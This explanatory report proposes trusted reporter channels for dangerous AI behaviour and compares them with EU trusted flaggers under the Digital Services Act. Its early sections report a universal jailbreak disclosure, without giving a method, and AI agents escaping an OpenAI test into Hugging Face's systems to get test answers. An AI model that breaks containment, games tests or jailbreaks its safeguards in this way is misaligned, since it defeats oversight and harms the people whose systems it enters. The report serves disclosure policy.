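# Trusted reporter channels for dangerous AI model behaviour

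## What a trusted reporter channel is

A trusted reporter channel lets a vetted outside organisation report dangerous behaviour in an AI model and have its report examined ahead of others. Organisations are vetted through accreditation, in which a regulator or another body decides whether they meet set criteria. That body can also suspend or withdraw accreditation. Reports may go to the developer (the company that trains the model and decides on its release), to a public authority, or to both. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, already provides a similar channel. It requires platforms to prioritise notices of illegal content from accredited organisations known as trusted flaggers.

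An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to answer questions, write code or, when connected to other software, carry out tasks by itself. Developers add safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or using a separate filter that can block its answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

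In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, the developer of the Grok models, at the address the company gives for reporting problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. This is the reporter's account, and xAI may have acted without telling him. But a reporter who hears nothing cannot tell whether anyone read the message, tried to reproduce the result or fixed the problem, and publishing the method to force an answer would give it to people who want to use it. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, count uncertainty about what to report, when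 and to whom among the main obstacles for outside researchers.

### What there is to report

Reports about a model can concern four different things, which need different evidence and lead to different remedies.

A hazardous capability is something a model can do that could help cause severe harm. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show what the model could do against a defended one. Such a finding can matter even if no safeguard has failed, and there may be nothing to repair. The useful responses are to limit who gets access or to warn the people whose systems are exposed. The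 same skill can also help defenders, which is why *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) calls such capabilities "dual-use". It recommends that developers tell government and other companies about them early.

Barton-Cooper's email to xAI concerned a failed safeguard, where the developer had meant to block the behaviour but the block failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, although Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others unlock a wide range of harmful output.

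An incident is an event in which a model caused harm or nearly did. In 2026, AI agents (models that pursue a task over many steps using software tools) broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. By then, according to KQED, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face knew about the incident before OpenAI did, which is a good reason for developers to have a way to hear from outsiders.

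Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions and finds that the EU's AI Act requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Most categories in California's law on advanced models require harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The wider definition is better for a channel meant to give warning, because a near miss can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

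Finally, a report may concern a breach of the developer's own commitments. Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take at each level of risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without precautions that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Such a report doesn't require jailbreaking a model, because the evidence is in documents, and deciding who is right is closer to a legal question than a technical one.

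A single event can fall under more than one of these headings. The Hugging Face breach was an incident, but it also revealed a capability and showed that monitoring had failed to raise an alert.

### The parts of a channel

Whoever runs a reporting channel has to decide who may use it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems that accept reports about AI and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous. A company may also have different rules for different dangers. Anthropic requires researchers to be accepted and to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can submit jailbreaks related to chemical or biological weapons to its bounty programme, but anyone may send it a jailbreak that gets its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

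A channel's scope determines which reports it accepts. Several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, so a researcher with a serious jailbreak to report may find a working channel that does not cover it. Disclosure laws also have limited scope. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the Hugging Face breach fell outside California's incident disclosure rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

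The obvious recipient for a report is the developer, which can change the model but has a commercial interest in seeing the problem as minor. A regulator has less reason to play down a finding and may have powers to compel the developer to act, but a reporter who fears legal trouble may hesitate to write to one. To address that fear in aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on the regulator's behalf. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this arrangement as a way of encouraging people to come forward. Reports could also go to a clearinghouse, a central body that passes them to everyone affected. This would be most useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

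The recipient must next triage the reports, ranking them by urgency and credibility before anyone investigates them in depth. The reporting form that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the ordinary process stops and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because holding the evidence may itself be a crime. For other reports, a developer needs enough detail to reproduce the behaviour, including the exact version of the model and whether the reporter used it through a website or another company's product, but most existing forms collect little more than the model's name.

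Judging urgency is harder, because developers grade jailbreaks by their own rubrics, often unpublished, and one company may treat as minor what another considers an emergency. Recipients also have to judge whether a report is credible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that attackers could flood a reporting system with false reports to distract regulators from real ones, and that AI could make the false ones more convincing. Accreditation mainly addresses this problem. It lets the recipient assume the reporter has taken some care, but it does not establish that any particular report is true or urgent.

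Deadlines can apply to acknowledging a report, deciding on it and fixing the fault, and can also set when the reporter may publish. Where no law sets a deadline, reporters sometimes set their own. When Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, finds a security vulnerability (it counts universal jailbreaks as one), it tells the developer first and then generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing. It can agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets no fixed period for faults of behaviour such as flattery or manipulation, partly because some of them have no known fix, so secrecy would achieve little.

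What the recipient owes the reporter can range from nothing to a reasoned decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's products and got no acknowledgement. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* found in early 2025 that civil society groups were collecting incident reports but that no mechanism committed companies or governments to respond to them. The most valuable thing a developer can offer may be a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or cut off their access. Testing a safeguard often means breaking the developer's terms of use, so a researcher who reports the results without that promise is often admitting a breach that the developer could act on.

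Some channels allow appeals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that if a reporter thinks the developer has graded a finding too low, an independent expert should check the grade against a published rubric. If the developer's leadership overrode the expert, public statistics would include the override. A developer might also want to appeal if it considers a reporter's claims wrong. Customers might want to appeal if a report led the developer to withdraw a feature they relied on.

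Reporters and developers disagree most often about publication. The bounty programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI require researchers to keep their findings confidential, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Full openness could help malicious actors, so Transluce reserves the right to withhold details that would mainly benefit them. A middle option is to publish summary figures, such as how many reports arrived, how serious they were and how long the fixes took, which would let outsiders judge a channel without learning how to attack a model.

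### Notices, orders and those who send them

A notice is a request to assess something, whereas an order obliges its recipient to act. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers the two in separate articles, and the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* makes clear that even a trusted flagger's notice leaves the decision with the platform. Barton-Cooper's email to xAI was a notice. The US government went well beyond a notice in June 2026, when it shut down access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. A mistaken notice wastes some of the recipient's time, but a mistaken order can take a product away from all its users, so the case for letting private organisations send priority notices does not justify letting them issue orders.

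Unlike an ordinary user, an accredited reporter has shown its competence beforehand. The Commission gives trusted flaggers priority because it expects their notices to be more accurate than an average user's. But ordinary users and unaffiliated researchers still find things that nobody else does. Reuters described thousands of AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, trading test answers on an abandoned German wiki. Afterwards, in September 2026, volunteers were finding one website after another where stray agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). If a priority lane crowded out such people, their information would be lost.

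Whistleblowers are current or former workers at the developer. They may have seen internal test results and emails that no outsider can obtain, and they most need protection from retaliation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives staff an internal route for AI safety concerns, and California law protects whistleblowers at the large developers. Contracted testers fall between insiders and outsiders. They often see more of a model than the public does, but they depend on the developer for access and may have signed agreements that limit what they can say. A regulator's role is mostly to receive reports. It may also accredit reporters and, where the law allows, issue an order based on a well-founded notice.

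Platform law is the natural comparison because the Digital Services Act already combines accreditation, priority handling and public reporting in one statute. The comparison is imperfect because a platform notice concerns specific items of content (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*), while a report about a model describes behaviour that someone must first reproduce. The eight cases therefore come from software security and AI governance as well as platform regulation. Together they show each part of a channel operating under real deadlines and amid disputes over who was right.

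## Trusted flaggers in EU law

Article 22 of the Digital Services Act sets out how an organisation becomes a trusted flagger and what platforms must then do for it. National regulators had accredited 90 organisations in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026), up from 16 in January 2025 (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Article 22 Digital Services Act*). The 90 include child protection hotlines, fact-checkers, consumer groups, copyright holders, private anti-piracy firms and a few public bodies. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, says trusted flaggers send about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive.

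### How an organisation gets the status

Only organisations based in the EU can hold trusted flagger status. They apply to the Digital Services Coordinator of their member state, the national regulator that supervises platforms under the Act. According to *Trusted flaggers*, a guide from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, an applicant must show that it has expertise in detecting, identifying and reporting illegal content, is independent of any provider of online platforms, and submits notices diligently, accurately and objectively.

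Each trusted flagger has expertise in a particular field, and platforms need not prioritise its notices outside that field. The European Commission's public list of flaggers gives the field of each, such as scams and fraud for the Central Bank of Ireland and animal welfare for the French branch of the animal charity IFAW.

The independence test covers only ties to platforms. Its wording does not exclude an organisation that depends on the state or on commercial clients, and coordinators have some discretion over applicants that receive money from platforms. The Austrian coordinator accredited two organisations that platforms partly fund, because it judged the sums too small to compromise their independence. The German internet industry association eco, which runs a hotline for illegal content itself, argues that coordinators should assess whether an applicant makes its decisions independently,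 regardless of who contributes to its budget. In its *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026), eco warns that a stricter rule would shut out hotlines with up to 30 years of experience. A similar test for people who report on AI models would raise the same question about independence, since many outside testers depend on developers for access.

Applicants usually demonstrate objectivity with a record of successful notices, meaning notices that the platform acted on. Van de Kerkhof argues that a good record may show only that platforms deferred to the applicant, since a platform has little reason to argue with an expert over one post. Evidence about AI models could be more reliable, because a developer can try to reproduce a reported jailbreak.

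The accreditation procedure varies by country. In Finland an applicant could just contact the coordinator, while Denmark and Austria required a form. eco found that some coordinators had accredited several organisations within months of their applications, while others had large backlogs and no published timetable. In interviews with flaggers, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) also found that accreditation can be cumbersome. Coordinators have reasons to be selective. Under the Act's preamble they should keep the number of flaggers down, and priority becomes less useful as more organisations share it.

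Once one coordinator grants the status, it applies throughout the EU to every platform that Article 22 covers, wherever the platform is based. A small charity therefore doesn't have to negotiate with each company, and it can act as a trusted flagger even on platforms that never ran their own scheme. But much of the law on illegal content is national. Hungary bans some LGBT-related content in advertising that is lawful elsewhere in the EU, and van de Kerkhof worries that a Hungarian flagger could get such content removed in other countries if a platform was not paying attention. He suggests that platforms block disputed content only in the country whose law it breaks.

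### From notice to decision

A trusted flagger uses the same kind of notice that Article 16 makes available to everyone. The sender has to explain why the content is illegal, say where it is, identify themselves, and include a statement of good faith. Under Article 22, the platform must give a trusted flagger's notice priority, and process and decide on it "without undue delay". The article doesn't set a deadline in hours, unlike some other laws on illegal content. A platform with a queue of flaggers' notices also has to rank them, and eco wants platforms to do this by severity and urgency.

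The platform still decides whether to remove flagged content, and it removes it only if it agrees with the flagger's legal assessment (eco, *Trusted Flagger*, 2026). A flagger cannot compel the platform to act, but the flagger can record a refusal in its own annual report. A coordinator who sees a platform ignoring good notices may investigate the platform.

Users can challenge a removal through the platform's complaints system and then before an out-of-court dispute body. But the Act doesn't require the platform to tell them that a trusted flagger reported their post, which makes it hard for them to hold the flagger to account.

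The trusted flagger system depends on a legal definition of illegal content, which covers information that breaks EU law or a member state's law that is itself compatible with EU law. People disagree about where hate speech begins, but the flagger and the platform are applying the same statute. AI developers have no comparable legal definition for deciding which jailbreaks are dangerous enough to need an urgent response.

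### Reports, suspension and revocation

Every trusted flagger must publish a yearly report on how many notices it sent, what types of illegal content they concerned and what the platforms did about them. Readers can use the report to check whether the flagger stays within its field and whether platforms respond.

A platform that receives a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices from one flagger can send the evidence to the coordinator that accredited it. If the coordinator opens an investigation, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation and may revoke it afterwards. Coordinators in other countries cannot revoke it. Article 23 also lets platforms themselves stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones.

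Much of this oversight depends on platforms complaining about flaggers, and a platform that finds it easier to remove a post than to dispute a notice may never complain. eco objects that the Commission's draft guidelines would make complaining even harder by asking platforms for a detailed assessment of the flagger's errors. eco would have platforms submit substantial evidence and leave the analysis to the coordinator. That would expose more bad flaggers, but it would also help a company silence a troublesome one, because a flagger loses its priority during an investigation. An AI developer would have the same temptation to silence an accredited tester who criticised it.

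Trusted flagger status has no expiry date. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* points out that an organisation could keep its privileged access for years after losing its staff or changing its purpose. The group, which works on freedom of expression and privacy in the technology industry, wants flaggers with government links to reapply every two years and show that enough of their notices were precise and well supported.

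### The voluntary schemes

Platforms gave some reporters priority long before the Act. EU law generally shields a hosting company from liability for users' illegal content until the company knows about it. A notice can supply that knowledge, so companies had a reason to want good notices and to deal with them quickly. *On "Trusted" Flaggers* (Appelman and Leerssen, 2022) describes the resulting arrangements. YouTube gave its flaggers priority review, a tool for reporting many videos at once and feedback on its decisions. In return, the flaggers signed non-disclosure agreements, and YouTube did not publish who they were, how many there were or how often it agreed with them.

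Hotlines for child sexual abuse material had an especially developed system. An expert analyst at the hotline assesses an image, reports it to the police and the platform, and adds its digital fingerprint to a database so that other companies can block copies automatically. This works partly because the material is illegal in any context, and partly because companies, governments and the public all want it removed. Copyright holders obtained the most far-reaching privileges. Some platforms removed whatever certain rights-holders reported and reviewed the removal afterwards, if at all, which in practice let those rights-holders make the moderation decisions.

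Governments then began to formalise the practice. Under a 2016 EU code of conduct on hate speech, large platforms promised to work with trusted reporters from civil society, who sent 1,306 of the 4,353 notices in the code's 2021 monitoring exercise. Germany's 2017 law on social networks, which is no longer in force, let complaint bodies submit notices on the public's behalf but did not accredit them. More than a third of the complaints YouTube received under that law came from users who said they belonged to such a body. Google said it had no way to verify this, a problem that accreditation by a regulator solves.

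The older schemes continue alongside Article 22. The Commission's May 2026 study counted 47 of them, according to Radel-Cormann: platforms ran 31, civil society groups 12 and government organisations four. Organisers often chose members by reputation. A voluntary scheme can be more flexible than a statutory one, and it can admit groups from outside the EU that could not qualify under Article 22. But it depends on the company's goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *More Questions Than Flags* found that several of the civil society groups interviewed did not know platforms' escalation channels existed. Platforms had little incentive to advertise the channels, since they could not vet and resolve every report they would receive. The voluntary programmes that AI developers now run also depend on goodwill, because the company sets the terms and can narrow or close the channel.

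### Expertise, power or a gesture

Critics and defenders of trusted flaggers often have different organisations in mind. Appelman and Leerssen sort the arguments into three accounts of what flaggers do.

Defenders argue that trusted flaggers bring expertise to moderation and make it more inclusive. A few companies control a great deal of online speech, and their moderators often miss local context. A group that knows a community can recognise a threat that means nothing to an outsider. It can also act for people who lack the time or knowledge to pursue a complaint, such as victims of harassment.

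Critics argue that trusted flaggers hold unaccountable power. Their job is to get content removed, and they have no matching duty to protect the people who posted it. Supporters defend priority handling in the name of marginalised groups, but police forces and copyright holders benefit most because they have the money and staff to monitor platforms at scale. Platforms lose little by removing too much and can say they relied on the flaggers' expertise.

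Appelman and Leerssen also suggest, more cynically, that these partnerships may be a performance of inclusion, in which a company benefits mainly from being seen to consult outsiders. This fits the secrecy of the early schemes. It also fits a point van de Kerkhof takes from the same essay, that platforms talk more readily about their work with charities than about their work with governments and rights-holders.

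These accounts predate the final text of the Act, which addresses some of the criticism by requiring a public list of trusted flaggers and annual reports on their work. The Act does less about the imbalance of resources, since a charity and an anti-piracy firm get the same right to priority but the firm can usually send more notices.

The dispute intensified once coordinators began accrediting organisations. In November 2024 the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier defended trusted flaggers as a contribution to "democratic hygiene". Lindner, a professor of public law at the University of Augsburg, replied that Ruschemeier had ignored serious dangers to free expression and the rule of law.

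The evidence that van de Kerkhof collects on whether priority leads platforms to approve notices without proper review is mixed. An evaluation of the German law found that platforms removed 18% of what complaint bodies reported, compared with 14% of what individual users reported. Experts should do somewhat better than the public, so a gap of that size does not suggest that platforms were deferring to them. A 2017 study of copyright notices found much higher removal rates for rights-holders with privileged access, often without significant review. This may be because a pirated film is usually easier to identify than unlawful speech, but rights-holders also posed a stronger legal threat to platforms.

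Van de Kerkhof is more concerned about flaggers that are part of the state. A government that wants to restrict speech normally needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary in a democratic society. An informal request can lead a platform to remove the same speech without anyone applying those tests. The platform may comply because it knows the sender, or another part of the same government, can regulate it.

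Courts outside the EU have only partly resolved how free expression limits government requests to platforms. Israel's High Court held that requests from a police cyber unit are acts of the state and need a legal basis, but it found no direct violation of free expression without proof that the platforms had stopped judging for themselves. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about White House requests to remove Covid-19 misinformation, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the requests were coercive. When van de Kerkhof wrote, no EU court had ruled on trusted flaggers and free expression.

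Platforms sometimes refuse government requests. When the Dutch interior ministry flagged election disinformation, Facebook did not comply. That example rests on only five requests, however, and Facebook agreed when the ministry asked it to restore accounts and posts. Authorities also have less need for flagger status because the Act lets them issue formal removal orders, which carry legal safeguards. Finally, an Article 22 notice can cover only illegal content, which should prevent officials from using a company's broader house rules to remove lawful speech.

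This last protection has a gap because the annual reports need not cover complaints made under a platform's own rules. Amazon, Facebook and Instagram said they would bring accredited flaggers into their existing portals, which usually accept such complaints as well as those based on law. Van de Kerkhof thinks state flaggers should have to state in each notice the law they rely on, their aim and the remedy they want. Dutch authorities reported sending up to 500 notices a year, so he thinks the paperwork would be manageable.

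### The draft guidelines

On 29 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers*, which cover how to apply Article 22. The guidelines, which would not be binding, are meant to help coordinators decide when to award, suspend or revoke trusted flagger status, and to explain the duties of platforms and flaggers.

Several provisions of the draft address the free-expression critique. Platforms should tell users when a restriction followed a trusted flagger's notice, which the Act does not require. Flaggers' annual reports should detail each notice, including the law it relied on and whether the platform disputed it. Coordinators should check that applicants are free from political influence as well as independent of platforms. The draft also makes clear that platforms must still assess each priority notice carefully.

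The *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) supports that clarification. The two free-expression groups want the Commission to go further and acknowledge that platforms may check a trusted flagger's claims less thoroughly than other claims. They also object to a passage suggesting that one careful assessment could let a platform identify the content as illegal in other member states, where different law may apply. eco objects to the draft's recommendation of dedicated channels for flaggers and a software interface for sending notices in bulk, saying the Act requires neither.

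Paragraph 31 recommends that national authorities with the power to order the removal of illegal content should not also hold trusted flagger status. A department of such an authority may still qualify if it has enough autonomy in its management and operations and cannot issue orders itself. Jahangir describes two examples from the draft. In the example of good practice, a coordinator turns down a market surveillance authority that can issue removal orders, because platforms could not tell whether it was writing to them as a flagger or as an authority. In the example of poor practice, a platform treats notices from an autonomous department as orders, although the department cannot issue any.

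The exception for departments is controversial because a platform can misread a request as a command even when the department has done nothing wrong, as in the second example. The Global Network Initiative wants the Commission to drop the exception, partly because the draft does not define sufficient autonomy. It adds that a police unit without power to issue orders may still have an interest in the outcome because it is investigating the person whose post it reports. EFF and ARTICLE 19 would generally exclude law enforcement altogether. Even eco, which represents the companies that receive the notices, doubts that anyone could distinguish a non-binding notice from an order in practice.

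A channel for AI models would need a version of this rule. Governments run some of the most capable testing institutes, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation. But the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so a developer may read a priority notice from one of these institutes as an order.

The Commission has not yet finalised the guidelines, as far as the public record shows. It took comments until 10 July and planned to adopt the guidelines in the second half of 2026 (European Commission, *Targeted consultation*, 2026). They were still a draft on 18 November, when Jahangir wrote about them. The European Board for Digital Services, where national coordinators meet with the Commission, met the next day. The published summary of that meeting (2026) covers online scams and election guidelines but does not mention trusted flaggers.

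### The Frontex proposal

On 27 October 2026, the Commission proposed that the EU's border agency, Frontex, seek trusted flagger status. The Commission's own guidelines were still unfinished. None of the 90 existing flaggers is an EU agency or a law enforcement body. The public bodies among them include financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal that report scams.

The plan is part of a wider reform of Frontex and would create an Online Monitoring and Response Centre inside the agency. Its staff would monitor public social media posts and notify platforms of illegal material. Frontex could also ask national authorities to issue orders under Articles 9 and 10 of the Digital Services Act. An Article 9 order requires a platform to act against illegal content, and an Article 10 order requires it to hand over information about a user.

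The Commission argues that smuggling networks use social media to organise unauthorised border crossings, are becoming more professional and adapt quickly to new technology. It maintains that the proposal preserves the distinction between notices and orders, because platforms would still assess what Frontex sent them and national authorities would issue any orders.

The plan quickly drew opposition. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, reported that by 30 October a member of the European Parliament was warning that it would put online speech "under a border agency's watch". In a mid-November letter, published as EFF's *Civil Society Letter Urges Commission to Withdraw Proposal Giving Frontex Powers* (2026), 28 rights groups asked the Commission to withdraw the powers. They argue that platforms will inevitably treat the agency's notices as "proxy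 takedown orders". They also doubt that national authorities would judge requests from an EU agency independently, or that users would learn what had happened and be able to contest it. Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, adds that Frontex has a poor record of protecting people's rights at the border.

Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe told Jahangir that the proposal contradicts the Commission's own draft guidelines. It may not if they are read literally, because paragraph 31 concerns national authorities that can issue orders, whereas Frontex is an EU agency that could only request them. Flaggers also already take cases to the authorities. In the 2021 hate speech exercise, trusted reporters sent 315 of their notices to the police or other national bodies as well as to the platform. But the reason behind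 paragraph 31 applies to Frontex with some force, because a platform that rejected one of its notices would know that Frontex, unlike a charity, had a formal route to request an order against the same post.

The centre's remit covers content related to smuggling and violence at borders, as well as disinformation and what the proposal calls hybrid threats. Much disinformation is lawful, and a trusted flagger's notice may concern only illegal content, so the priority channel would not cover some of what the centre found. The proposal would also let Frontex work with authorities in non-EU countries on how to respond to the content it identifies.

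Allen also pointed out that the Act has no explicit safeguard against governments overreaching through trusted flaggers. Frontex would still have to obtain the status. A coordinator could refuse it by following the reasoning in paragraph 31, but would not be obliged to.

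## What platforms did with trusted flaggers' notices

In 2026 trusted flaggers published results for 2025, the first year with the status for many of them. The share of reported items that platforms removed varied widely. X removed less than a quarter of what a French child protection group reported, while Meta acted on almost every report from a Lithuanian group that tracks scams. Some platforms also responded well to one flagger and badly to another, so a low removal rate does not by itself show that a platform neglects its duties.

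### Results for 2025

The French group e-Enfance runs 3018, a national helpline for young people facing online abuse. Its *Transparency Report 2025* covers the full calendar year, in which the group sent 1,946 removal requests as a trusted flagger. It sent another 2,199 about private messaging services, which Article 22 does not cover. The table shows the group's results on eight platforms and the level it assigned to each platform's reporting channel.

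| Platform | Notices | Removals | Removal rate | Channel level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% | 1 |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% | 1 |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% | 2 |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% | 4 |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% | 2 |
| Discord | 44 | 20 | 45% | 1 |
| Telegram | 36 | 29 | 81% | 2 |
| Roblox | 7 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

More than half of the requests went to TikTok, which removed most of what e-Enfance reported. Instagram, Snapchat, X and YouTube together removed 46%.

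e-Enfance sorted the channels into six levels. A level 1 platform has a dedicated portal that recognises trusted flaggers, tracks their notices and handles follow-up and appeals. Level 2 is a dedicated form or email address, where the flagger cannot see how far a notice has got. At level 3, flaggers have to use the contact point that the Digital Services Act requires for authorities, with no guarantee of priority. e-Enfance put only the shopping site Shein there. A level 4 platform has one form or address for everybody but mentions trusted flaggers, and promises them priority in principle. Level 5 platforms, such as Temu and Twitch, do not mention flaggers at all, so they may process an expert's notice as an ordinary complaint. At level 6 the reporting mechanism is missing or does not work.

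A better channel did not reliably lead to more removals. Instagram and Discord have level 1 portals but removed a smaller share of the flagged content than Telegram, which has only a dedicated address or form. The numbers for Discord and Telegram are small, and the type of content flagged may have differed between platforms. A portal mainly helps a flagger track a notice, and the platform can reject the notice as easily as one sent by another channel.

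These figures may understate what platforms did. Snapchat, Roblox and Yubo sometimes told e-Enfance that they had taken appropriate measures without saying which. A platform might have warned the user, temporarily suspended the account or blocked the content only in France. e-Enfance considers such steps insufficient if the content stays online, and its helpline cannot tell a victim what happened when the platform's answer is vague.

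HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, had more success than e-Enfance on some of the same platforms. HateAid's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) covers 420 items that the organisation reported between June and December, of which platforms removed 271 (65%). Facebook removed 172 of HateAid's 182 items (95%), compared with 30% of e-Enfance's. Instagram removed 89% of HateAid's items and 56% of e-Enfance's. HateAid reports that X removed 48 of 62 items (77%), but it sent X 73 notices in all. Counting every notice would lower the rate to 66%, still far above e-Enfance's 23%.

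The two groups report different kinds of content. Nearly half of HateAid's notices concerned insults, which are a crime in Germany, and about 40% concerned images that violated the rights of the person shown. e-Enfance deals with harassment, sexual blackmail and impersonation affecting young people, where context may matter more. The two countries' laws also differ. Any of these differences could help explain the gap, as could how each group writes notices or counts removals.

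HateAid had much less success with pornography sites. It sent them 103 notices about sexual deepfakes and intimate images published without consent. The sites answered 16 of the notices and removed the content in 15 of those cases. Some sites had no reporting form, so HateAid wrote to the site's operator or hosting company. These sites received most of the notices on which HateAid never got a decision.

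*Reports of illegal content are not being adequately processed by platforms* (Federation of German Consumer Organisations, 2026) describes similar problems with fake shops, false health claims and unsafe products. The federation reported content on 13 platforms between June and December 2025, and the platforms deleted about half of it. Some replied late, inadequately or not at all. The sample was small. Table.Media (2026) puts it at 60 items in *Platforms show significant shortcomings according to VZBV*.

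Individual cases are more informative than the average here. *The Trusted Flagger system still has issues* (heise online, 2026) reports that Facebook took seven days to act on an offer of "handmade" cow shoes for €25, supposedly in aid of an animal sanctuary. The same shoes cost €3 on Temu. AliExpress deleted none of the three items that the federation reported, although one was a children's toy that sellers may not offer in the EU. The federation also complained to the German coordinator that Google was breaking the Digital Services Act. Google, which invented trusted flagging at YouTube, did not respond to heise's questions about how the system was working. The federation has since begun passing some cases to its own lawyers, the slow route that flagger status was supposed to make less necessary.

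Point de Contact, a French hotline, had far better results overall. It received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classed 45,086 pieces of content as illegal. Platforms and hosting services removed 97% of the content it notified but only 64% of intimate images shared without consent, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). If both rates were calculated in the same way, these images made up at most about one in twelve of the items notified, because a larger share would have pulled the overall rate below 97%. A single average can therefore hide poor results for a group of victims who urgently need help.

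Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that studies disinformation and online scams, had the highest takedown rate. Its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* counts 1,468 reports to Meta between April and December, of which 1,465 led to a takedown. The reports covered 26,255 Facebook pages, or about 18 per report. Debunk.org looked for networks of pages that advertised the same fraudulent sites, and it archived the advertisements as evidence. It also chose advertising that broke Meta's own rules, so Meta could usually act without deciding a question of national law.

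### The work behind a notice

*There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) is an interview study of what flaggers' work involves. At the end of October 2025, the researchers emailed all 46 organisations then on the public list. They interviewed eight people from the seven that took part, for about an hour each. They identified recurring themes in the transcripts and discussed them in a 90-minute workshop with people from five of the organisations. No participant disputed any theme, and the last two interviews produced no new ones. But only 15% of the organisations took part, and the researchers did not interview platforms or regulators. The study is better evidence of what problems flaggers meet than of how common those problems are.

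One organisation needed six to seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time to become accredited, and HateAid's application took eight months. Applicants had to supply financial and organisational records and prove they had the necessary legal and language skills. Accreditation brought no money. Some organisations shared the work among whoever had time, and one participant knew of groups that had not applied because nobody would pay them.

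After accreditation, one participant said, staff find a violation, save the evidence, write the report and divide it to fit the platform's form. For their annual report, they also record when the platform confirms receipt, when it answers and when the content disappears. e-Enfance spends 60 to 75 minutes on an average report. At that rate, its 1,946 notices would have taken roughly 1,950 to 2,430 hours, more than one person's full-time work for a year.

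The platforms' reporting forms added to flaggers' work. Meta's portal accepted 20 links at a time, so an organisation that used to email one long list had to send several notices. Another platform accepted ten links at a time, and flaggers had to request access again if they took more than an hour to enter them. One company asked for a personal phone number to open the organisation's account. YouTube's form for flaggers accepted videos and whole channels but not individual comments, so HateAid had to report comments through the form for ordinary users.

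Some forms also give flaggers little space to explain their notices. HateAid found that TikTok allowed 200 characters to name the law and 400 to explain how the content broke it, while YouTube allowed 200 for the explanation. One platform with such a limit sometimes rejected notices, saying they gave no clear reasons. A short form works better for reporting a pirated film than for reporting an insult whose meaning depends on the conversation around it. A form for AI models would need even more space, because a developer may have to repeat a long series of prompts to reproduce a jailbreak.

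One participant suspected that platforms deliberately made reporting difficult because removals cost them revenue. Sekwenz and colleagues could not establish the motive, and think platforms may also have still been learning how to apply the law. Meta, TikTok and Google did contact HateAid after its accreditation to explain their channels, and e-Enfance credits regular meetings with platforms for improvements to their tools.

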